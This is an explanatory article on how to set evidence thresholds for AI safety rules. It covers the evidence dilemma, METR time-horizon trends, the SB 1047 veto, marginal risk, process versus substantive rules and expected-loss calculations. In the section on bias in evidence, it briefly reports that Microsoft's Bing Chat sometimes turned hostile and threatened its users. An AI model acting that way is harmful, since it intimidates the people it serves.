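# Evidence-based AI safety policy and how to set evidence thresholds when the technology changes fast

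## What evidence-based AI policy means

Evidence-based AI policy means basing rules for artificial intelligence on research into what AI systems can do, what harm they cause and which measures reduce that harm. The rules may be laws, regulators' orders, or commitments AI companies make about their own products. Many governments, companies and researchers endorse the idea, including people who agree on little else about AI. They disagree about what it requires in practice, largely because evidence about a new AI system often arrives after the decision it could have informed.

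### From clinical trials to government programmes

The evidence-based approach comes from medicine. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Researchers randomly assigned patients to the drug and bed rest or to bed rest alone, so little besides the drug could explain a difference in survival between the groups. Randomised trials became the usual way to prove that a treatment works. In the early 1990s physicians at McMaster University in Canada coined the term "evidence-based medicine" for the wider practice of choosing treatments based on published research instead of custom or seniority.

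Governments borrowed the method for their own programmes. Starting in 1968, researchers funded by the US government randomly assigned low-income families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania to different levels of guaranteed income, to see whether the payments made people work less. In January 2019 President Trump signed the bipartisan Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which requires federal agencies to write plans for building evidence, appoint an evaluation officer and share non-sensitive data with researchers. The Act covers how agencies learn about their programmes but doesn't set a level of proof that new rules must meet.

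No single level of evidence suits every field, because fields differ in what they can test. Health regulators can ask for randomised trials, or at least for careful observation of many patients, because a drug stays the same from one patient to the next and its effects usually show within months or years. A finance ministry cannot run a controlled trial of a national tax rise, so economic policy relies on theory and forecasts as well as data, and few people call a budget unscientific because it was not tested in a trial. AI policy falls between the two. Researchers can run thousands of controlled tests on a model, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, and the model may be out of date before the test results appear.

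### What counts, how much, and from whom

People who object that an AI rule lacks evidence may mean that the material offered does not count as evidence, that there is too little of it, or that the wrong party has had to produce it. People often confuse these objections, but each needs its own answer. A case from 2025 helps to distinguish them. Several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this in the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

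Anyone judging those releases has to decide what counts as evidence. Testing a model with virology exam questions is easy, but a model can answer them well and still be of little help with laboratory work. Trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work measure the danger more directly but take far longer. Biologists can be surveyed quickly, but they disagree with one another.

An *evidence standard* is how strong the evidence must be before a given measure is justified. In the 2025 case, a possibility that testing had not ruled out was enough to justify extra safeguards, though it might well not have been enough to justify scrapping the models. The standard therefore depends on the measure as well as the danger, and the same test results can justify a reporting duty but not a ban.

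The side with the *burden of proof* must supply the evidence, and it loses the case if it doesn't have enough. Which side has the burden matters most when tests are inconclusive. If a company must show that its model is safe, an inconclusive test means more safeguards, but if critics must show that the model is dangerous, the company can release it as planned.

### The vocabulary of the debate

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model in August 2025 but no longer is. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, virologists might mark a model's answers to a set of questions about growing viruses. *Marginal risk* is the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If novices get as far with a search engine and a textbook as they do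 with the model, its marginal risk is small, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

A *process rule* governs how developers work, such as a duty to run the virology evaluation and send the results to a regulator. A *substantive rule* limits what developers may build, release or do with a system, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above a set mark. Either kind of rule can have a *trigger*, a measured level at which an obligation begins. For example, a law might require the evaluation only for models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if stated evidence appears. For example, a company might promise that if a model outscores trained virologists, it will hold the model back until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards.

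People who set such rules can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is acting against a danger that turns out to be small or nonexistent. For example, a regulator blocks a model for a year, and later trials show that it never gave novices any real help. A *missed danger* is failing to act against a danger that turns out to be real, as when the regulator allows the model and someone uses it to make a pathogen.

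### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but gives missed dangers more time to do harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions" if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. For example, a legislature considering a compulsory test for biological risk may write a poor test into law if it acts now, and companies would then spend years passing it. If it waits for a good test, models that the test would have caught may already be in use.

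The dilemma is hardest for severe harms that have not happened yet, because the conclusive evidence might be the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these more uncertain but potentially severe risks from risks that already cause documented harm, such as AI-generated material used for fraud and blackmail. For fraud, the open questions are how common the harm is and what reduces it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, uses the same term in its *Preliminary Report* but stresses the risk that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. The United Nations (2026) press release repeats that version. A reader who sees only this version could mistake the dilemma for an argument for acting quickly. Bengio and colleagues also include the harm from bad early rules, and people who accept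 their description still disagree about whether such rules or waiting would do more harm.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is part of industry and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission judged that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

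Collingridge describes how technology becomes hard to change. Bengio and colleagues add that rules can too, which is a reason to prefer rules that a government can undo. Control over AI can also end more suddenly than control over the car, whose roads and suburbs took decades to build. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives up most control over it at once, because anyone can copy the file. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers of such models can neither monitor their use nor intervene against misuse.

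### How far the technology moves during one study

How much time policymakers have depends on how fast AI improves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Reuters story *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) described this as a doubling of "task complexity" and left out that the finding applied to software tasks.

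If a study takes *T* months and the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every *d* months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during the study. For an 18-month study and the panel's range of doubling times, the factor is about 6 to 23. Researchers who began with models able to handle two-hour tasks would publish when the best models handled tasks of 12 to 45 hours. For a six-month study, the factor would be about two to three. If turning the findings of the 18-month study into a rule took another year, the factor would be roughly 20 to 180.

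Newer estimates are towards the fast end of the range. The panel's own chart uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months since October 2024. METR (2026) recalculated its trend in January 2026 on a larger set of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the resulting doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals, as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161).

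| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, slow end | 7 months | 2.6 | 6 times |
| METR, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 2.8 | 7 times |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chart, since October 2024 | 4.6 months | 3.9 | 15 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 4.2 | 18 times |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, fast end | 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times |

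The confidence interval for the period since 2023 is wide, ranging from about 11 to 35 times growth over 18 months. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a study ends up describing models well behind the frontier.

These figures show the doubling of a model's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR finds out how long skilled professionals need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they can complete. A model with a two-hour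 horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because the test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that cannot be scored automatically.

METR has had trouble keeping the measure itself current. It added GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, in August 2025. In May 2026, when an 18-month study begun that August would have been half finished, METR posted a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. The long tasks it did have were also a weak basis for measurement, because METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

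How much this matters depends on what the estimates are used for. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The study-delay calculation uses only the doubling time, so it mostly still holds. A trigger set at a particular horizon would be less reliable, because a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress at the pace since 2023.

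Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but the first was much easier, so some past doublings took little improvement.

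The larger doubt is whether the trend holds outside tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. For ordinary office or research work, then, 6 to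 23 times is probably too high. It may be more accurate for cyberattacks, because a break-in, like a benchmark task, clearly succeeds or fails.

These figures help in judging how long a finding will stay current. They do not measure harm, and a model that handles tasks ten times longer is not ten times as dangerous. Some findings last longer than others. If a study shows that a model can help a novice culture a virus, more capable successors usually can too, unless their developers have added safeguards. But a finding that a model cannot help applies only to that model, and by the time it is published, the models in use may be several doublings ahead.

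## Deciding whether action should wait for evidence

Some people want governments to wait for strong evidence of danger before making AI rules. Others think waiting makes that evidence less likely to appear. Both sides argued their case during and after a fight over a California bill in 2024, and their disagreement has since narrowed.

### The veto of California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone create a new pathogen or bring down an electric grid, and take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. They would not have needed a licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

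Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to set the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She also pointed out that developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model could cause such harm. The bill nevertheless tied legal liability to guidance that did not exist yet.

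Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, called the risks well documented. He cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Lofgren wanted evidence of harm, but Wiener instead offered signs of growing capability and expert forecasts, so they disagreed about what counts as evidence even before considering how much was enough. On testing, Wiener replied that the federal standards agency had already published draft guidance and that the bill let the standards develop over time. He wrote that lawmakers who waited for standards to become completely clear would "never enact any legislation at all".

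Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, writing that a Californian law on AI and national security "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill selected models by their training cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

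Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted a better-aimed law, although people often cite the veto as an argument for waiting, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) groups it with objections to acting on dangers that nobody has observed. Newsom did not say what finding would make a law acceptable, and he gave no data for his forecast about smaller models. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

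### Reasons for a high evidence standard

The simplest reason to ask for strong evidence is that bad rules waste money and effort. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this case for the firm in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argues that computer systems built with AI already fall under laws that governments have developed over decades. Some past attempts to go further, such as putting backdoors into phones and encryption, failed and may have weakened security. He also lists false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies have since offered far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Others warned that faked videos would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful examples.

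Those failed warnings are a fair reason to be more sceptical of the next one, but they do not show that later models are safe. Within months of Casado's article, several developers could no longer rule out that their newest models would help novices make biological weapons.

Another reason to wait for evidence is lock-in. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an October 2026 blog post by a pseudonymous software engineer (prof serious, 2026), explains that a rule changes how engineers design a system, other systems are then built to fit it, and the design may outlive the reason for the rule. Revising the regulation may therefore be easier than undoing its technical consequences. Suppose a law required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model. Companies would stop publishing models and run them only on their own servers. Repealing the law five years later would not bring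 back the products that other people might have built on open models, and the companies that had grown up under the law would have an interest in keeping it.

A third worry is that lawmakers will address the wrong danger and then relax. Lofgren thought SB 1047 neglected harms that Californians were already suffering. Wiener answered that California usually considers bills one at a time, and that about 30 other AI bills were moving through the legislature, including several on deepfakes and discrimination. This is a good answer for California, but it would be weaker in Congress, where related proposals often pass together in one large package and an AI law might be the only one for years.

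How much these drawbacks matter depends on the rule. Lock-in, for example, matters far more for a ban than for a form that companies fill in once a year. Seventeen academics made this difference central to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement published five days before the veto. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They did not define "highly committal", but they evidently did not mean every rule, because they also favoured transparency requirements, suggested a registry of capable models, and asked for a system to give early warning of dangerous capabilities "as soon as possible".

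The statement is less useful for deciding when lawmakers should act. It ends with four milestones, without dates: a taxonomy of risks, research on marginal risk, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and point out that researchers had published a large catalogue of AI risks before the statement appeared, so the first milestone had arguably been reached.

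### The dispute over marginal risk

Both Casado and the 17 academics want policymakers to look at marginal risk, but they mean different things by it. Bommasani and colleagues use the term in its usual sense, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If 5 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 8 could do it with a new model, the marginal risk would be 3 in 100. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. On that definition, the extra three novices might not count at all, since people could misuse laboratory instructions before AI. A model that made ordinary fraud ten times cheaper would not count either, because fraud is an old crime. Casado's definition is therefore much harder to meet, and someone who agrees to "focus on marginal risk" should first ask which definition is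 meant.

The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose each new model lets three more novices in 100 succeed than the model before it. A regulator who compared each model with its predecessor would see an increase of only 3 in 100 each time, yet after four models successes would have risen from 5 in 100 to 17. Comparing every model with a search engine avoids this problem. Casado's proposed comparison with "existing computer systems" might not, because those could include last year's AI.

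Timing is also a problem, because researchers can measure marginal risk only for a model that exists. Casper and colleagues note that forecasts for future models "will always be speculative to some degree". Lawmakers who wait for measurements will therefore always be behind the newest models. Developers could shorten the delay by running the comparison before release, but a law may be needed to make them do it, and under Casado's rule lawmakers would have to wait for the results before passing that law.

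The idea is still worth keeping because it stops people from blaming AI for harm that would have happened anyway, and it can point to better remedies. For example, if most of the people who could make a pathogen could do so without AI, stricter checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA would protect against all of them, whether or not they used AI. The problem arises when people insist on having a measurement before anyone may require it to be made.

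### Bias in the evidence

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence that arrives is representative of the actual risks. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not, and that policymakers who rely on it will repeatedly overlook some kinds of danger.

One cause is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so outside researchers could not learn which decisions led to it.

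Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and easily check that it has stopped, but the model may still associate that group with more negative words and ideas. Safety tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many of them mostly tracked a model's general capability, so a model could score as safer just by being more capable.

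A disaster with no precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions, which helped engineers discount safety warnings, before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every launch would still complete nine in a row about one time in 20.

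Most researchers come from a few countries and have done well out of technology. Casper and colleagues give the example of India, where caste and religion divide people in ways that Western tests for bias may miss. They also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers published from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers discussed technical performance far more than users' rights. Hiscott (2025) reports in *Smokescreen* that only 2% of the papers mentioned any possible harm from the technology.

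Finally, the industry pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which paid for biased science and then called for more research.

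These points differ in strength. The Bing Chat case shows a company keeping useful information to itself. The funding figures show that ties are common, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the results are wrong. The *Challenger* argument needs the most care, because catastrophes that will never happen also lack precedent. Engineers at NASA had specific safety warnings, which were a stronger reason to stop than the absence of earlier accidents.

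Bias can also exaggerate danger. Hiscott notes that some AI leaders talk openly about the risks and might gain by exaggerating them if regulators then turned to their companies for guidance. The engineer who blogs as prof serious also worries that amplified fears help established companies by making it harder for new ones to find investment. So bias is a good reason to doubt reassuring results from interested parties and look for better ones, but it isn't evidence that any particular danger is real.

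### Interests behind the calls for evidence

Casper and colleagues directed the charge of industry influence at the 17 academics, writing that five of them had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies that AI rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president for AI research. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. The September 2024 statement lists only the academics' affiliations with universities and research institutes. In October 2024 they added a disclaimer saying that several of them had other affiliations, but it did not name them. Casper and colleagues still described the ties as undisclosed in 2025.

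Readers of an article supporting one side of a political argument should have been told this. That criticism concerns how the academics presented themselves and does not refute their proposals, some of which, such as transparency requirements and a model registry, would have put new burdens on the same companies. The dispute was also less hostile than it looks in print. Casper and colleagues thank two of the 17, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions, and both Bommasani and Stephen Casper worked on the first *International AI Safety Report*.

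"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado said at an event covered by Fortune (2024). He added that he should be one voice in the debate but had ended up driving it.

A larger study tested whether businesses supply the evidence they ask for. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. The researchers conclude that the low figure for businesses "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic.

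The figures are consistent with that suspicion but support it only weakly. A citation count does not measure the quality of the evidence, and a company may know a great deal from its own unpublished tests. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited 1.7 times as much as the businesses did, so some companies may leave it to their associations to cite research. Tran and colleagues also found little sign that companies were using the comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information, though they note that companies have stronger means of influence, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

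### Process rules and substantive rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule. Casper and colleagues compare a substantive rule, a ban on a food ingredient, with a process rule, a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. The ban is worth having only if the ingredient is harmful, while the label is useful either way, and most useful when people know least about what they are eating.

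Their main example is a duty to register any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computing power. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, which would be a serious problem if the law banned models above the threshold. A register would at worst make some companies fill in unnecessary forms, and the government would learn who is building the most powerful systems. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this general kind that they think governments could adopt without waiting.

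This also explains why each side of the lock-in argument accuses the other of blocking the evidence needed to settle it. The post by prof serious warns that restrictions prevent the experiments that would show whether the restrictions are needed, while Casper and colleagues warn that waiting prevents people from gathering the evidence they are waiting for. Both can be right, because a ban on releasing a model stops anyone from learning how people would use it, and without a reporting duty, that knowledge stays inside the company.

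Many real rules are harder to sort. SB 1047 would have required developers to run tests, which is a process rule, but also to take reasonable steps against any danger the tests found, which could have limited what they released. A process rule can also come too early if it requires companies to do something nobody yet knows how to do well. Lofgren's complaint about missing standards applied to the testing duty itself.

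A compulsory audit by outside experts is a harder case than a register. Suppose it costs $2 million and takes three months. The cost is 0.1% of the yearly budget of a company that spends $2 billion, but 10% for one that spends $20 million. The delay also matters, because rivals may release something better in the meantime. If the auditor can stop the release, the audit is effectively a licence and needs evidence as strong as a substantive rule would. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to assess their models' risks. That is a fair reply to those three companies, but it does not address the burden on a small competitor.

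*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU law requires regulators to fit their demands to their objectives, so tests of AI models should produce meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. A regulator proposing the $2 million audit could be asked which decision the result might change. If a bad result would lead the company to add safeguards against making pathogens, the audit could be well worth the money. Even a much cheaper audit would be a waste if nobody would act differently whatever it found.

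Reporting duties can also favour large firms, because a compliance department costs a small company a bigger share of its income. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold, but Newsom objected that small models may be dangerous too. One compromise is to ask every developer of a capable model for a short registration and only the largest for full reports. Large firms would still find it easier to comply, but the government would learn whether dangerous abilities were appearing in small models, a question Newsom and Wiener argued about without data.

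A badly written reporting duty can reduce what people know about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that written records of a danger can be used against them in court. If a law makes companies report only the dangers they know about, their safest course is not to look for any. The law therefore also has to require companies to look for dangers.

Some worry that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their reply is mostly right, though officials can misread a report, and an alarming test result may get more attention than its caveats.

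In all these cases, the label "process" is only a rough guide to how much evidence a rule needs. It matters more how burdensome the rule would be if the danger turned out to be small, whether the rule could be undone, and how much people would learn from it. A useful check, from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), is to ask whether the same action would be justified under every credible reading of the evidence. Banning a model would be justified only if it proved dangerous, whereas registering it would be justified either way.

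### How far the two camps have converged

In July 2025, all 17 academics and three others published a revised position much closer to that of Casper and colleagues, whose paper they cite. The experts Newsom had picked to help with AI policy after the veto included Fei-Fei Li, one of the original 17, and two of the newcomers, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to Courthouse News.

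The group now acknowledged that people had sometimes used the language of evidence to justify doing nothing, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. It said that policymakers should not sit idle while the evidence was weak. In 2024 the group had wanted further study of what companies should disclose and which companies a rule should cover. In 2025 it recommended that governments require major AI companies to reveal more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and closer monitoring of harm after release. The 2025 text dropped the sentence about "highly committal policy". Its acknowledgements listed authors' previously unnamed company ties, including Li's role at World Labs and Ion Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale.

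They still differ on how much governments should require. The academics wanted governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues included compulsory risk assessments, some by outsiders, among the measures governments could adopt at once. The academics warned against relying only on computing power to decide which companies a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that it is a poor measure but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Neither group has said how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model.

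Lawmakers have mostly settled on the common ground. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on frontier models that consist largely of process rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Some people who argue for waiting now also want such rules. The October 2026 post by prof serious opposes regulation based on speculative harms, but proposes an observatory with access to companies' data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct line to authorities that could quickly restrict a particular use. The authorities could act on test results and near misses before anyone was hurt. Lofgren's letter set a higher evidence standard by asking for evidence of harm. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, November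 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system to track the harm AI does.

Others have changed their positions less. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants light-touch federal rules and notes that anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto. Casado's firm, a16z, still prefers to rely on existing law. Where that falls short, its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* says new laws should be "evidence-based, clearly defining marginal risks". In practice, this leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants the new law, even if the companies hold most of the evidence.

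### Telling a sincere request from a delaying tactic

People who want better evidence and people who want no rules often use the same words. Asking a few questions can help tell them apart, since someone who really wants the evidence will usually have thought about the answers.

- **What result would be enough?** A 2024 commentary in the newsletter Transformer argued that people who are serious about evidence-based rules should name the findings that would make them act, and that a refusal to do so is grounds for suspicion. Casado asks for "a reasonable understanding" of marginal risk, and his opponents could never prove they had reached it. Lofgren was more specific, since she named the standardised tests that were missing.
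- **Could that result exist before the harm does?** Tests of what a model can do could exist in time, and so could reports of near misses. A record of mass casualties could not.
- **Who has the evidence, and does the person want them to share it?** Someone who opposes a rule for lack of evidence, and also opposes the reporting duty that would supply it, is asking for something they are helping to prevent.
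- **Does the demand change with the rule?** A person who wants the same proof for a registration form as for a ban probably objects to rules in general.
- **Do they hold their own claims to the same standard?** Casado wants thorough research on the risks, yet he calls AI "tremendously safe" on the strength of a few examples.
- **What do they stand to gain, and have they said so?** An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully. It doesn't make the claim false, and plenty of people with no money at stake are wrong.
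- **What happens if the research is inconclusive?** A serious proposal to wait has an end date and says what the government will do if the answer still isn't clear by then. Without one, every unclear result becomes a reason to wait for the next study.

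## Calculating how much evidence a measure needs

A government can use rough figures for the danger and the proposed measure to calculate how much evidence it needs. Even if the figures are guesses, the calculation shows which ones matter most.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a government is considering a law that would make AI developers test their models for help with biological weapons and fix any problems they find. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe of this kind without the law, and *L* the loss it would cause. Let *e* be the share of the harm that the law would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of the law. On average the law saves *p* × *e* × *L* a year, so it is worth having when

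*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose the law costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. (US regulators value each death avoided at roughly $13 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 75,000 deaths.) The law would prevent $200 billion of harm if the catastrophe happened, so the required probability is $1 billion divided by $200 billion, or 0.5% a year. Supporters of the law have to make a good case that the probability is higher than that, but they don't have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

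Other measures against the same catastrophe would need more or less evidence. The costs and effects in this table are invented, but the differences between the measures are realistic.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented | Required yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of capable models | $10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Compulsory testing and fixes | $1 billion | 20% | 0.5% |
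| Ban on the most capable models | $100 billion | 80% | 12.5% |

Even a cheap measure can need a high probability if it prevents too little harm. If the register prevented only a ten-thousandth of the harm, it would need a probability of 10%, nearly as high as the ban's. This calculation leaves out the value of what officials learn from the register. A government that could have the testing law should compare the ban with testing rather than with doing nothing. The ban would cost $99 billion more than testing and prevent a further 60% of the harm, so the probability would have to be at least 16.5% to justify choosing the ban over testing.

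Halving *e* doubles the required probability, so *e* matters as much as *p*, although most public argument is about *p*. If developers can pass the compulsory test without making their models any safer, *e* is close to zero and no level of danger would justify the law. People who are sure of the danger often forget to look for evidence that the measure works, which is as important as evidence that the danger is real.

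### Inductive risk

A government can calculate the same threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm wastes the $1 billion that the law costs. A missed danger causes $200 billion of harm that the law would have prevented, but saves the $1 billion, so its net cost is $199 billion. The required probability is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, or 1/200. If both mistakes cost the same, the required probability would be 50%. Anyone who wants proof that a catastrophe is more likely than not before passing the law is therefore treating a false alarm as at least as bad as a missed danger.

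Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot avoid weighing it. No evidence fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should want to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered that question.

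The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought scientists should leave such decisions to others. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he used the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that it contains no live virus might be good enough for a vet inoculating monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children, so no single verdict on the batch could suit both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give each a probability and let them weigh the consequences. For AI, this would mean that researchers estimate *p* and *e*, while elected politicians decide how to value *L* and *C* and whether to act.

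Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that this might be one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his view bore no resemblance to science as people know it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving them a degree of confirmation.

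Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised a more practical problem. Scientists make decisions that depend on the consequences of error long before they have a probability to report, and the people who use the final figure never see those decisions. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have read the same slides at least three times, most recently in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 disagreed about how to classify some growths, so they voted and called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin limits after the 1990 count.

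A pathologist can make dioxin look safer than it may be by calling every borderline growth harmless, or more dangerous by calling them all cancers. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but the rats on higher doses had other liver damage that identified them. The toxicologists faced a similar choice over the size of the study. With 50 female rats at each dose, they could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

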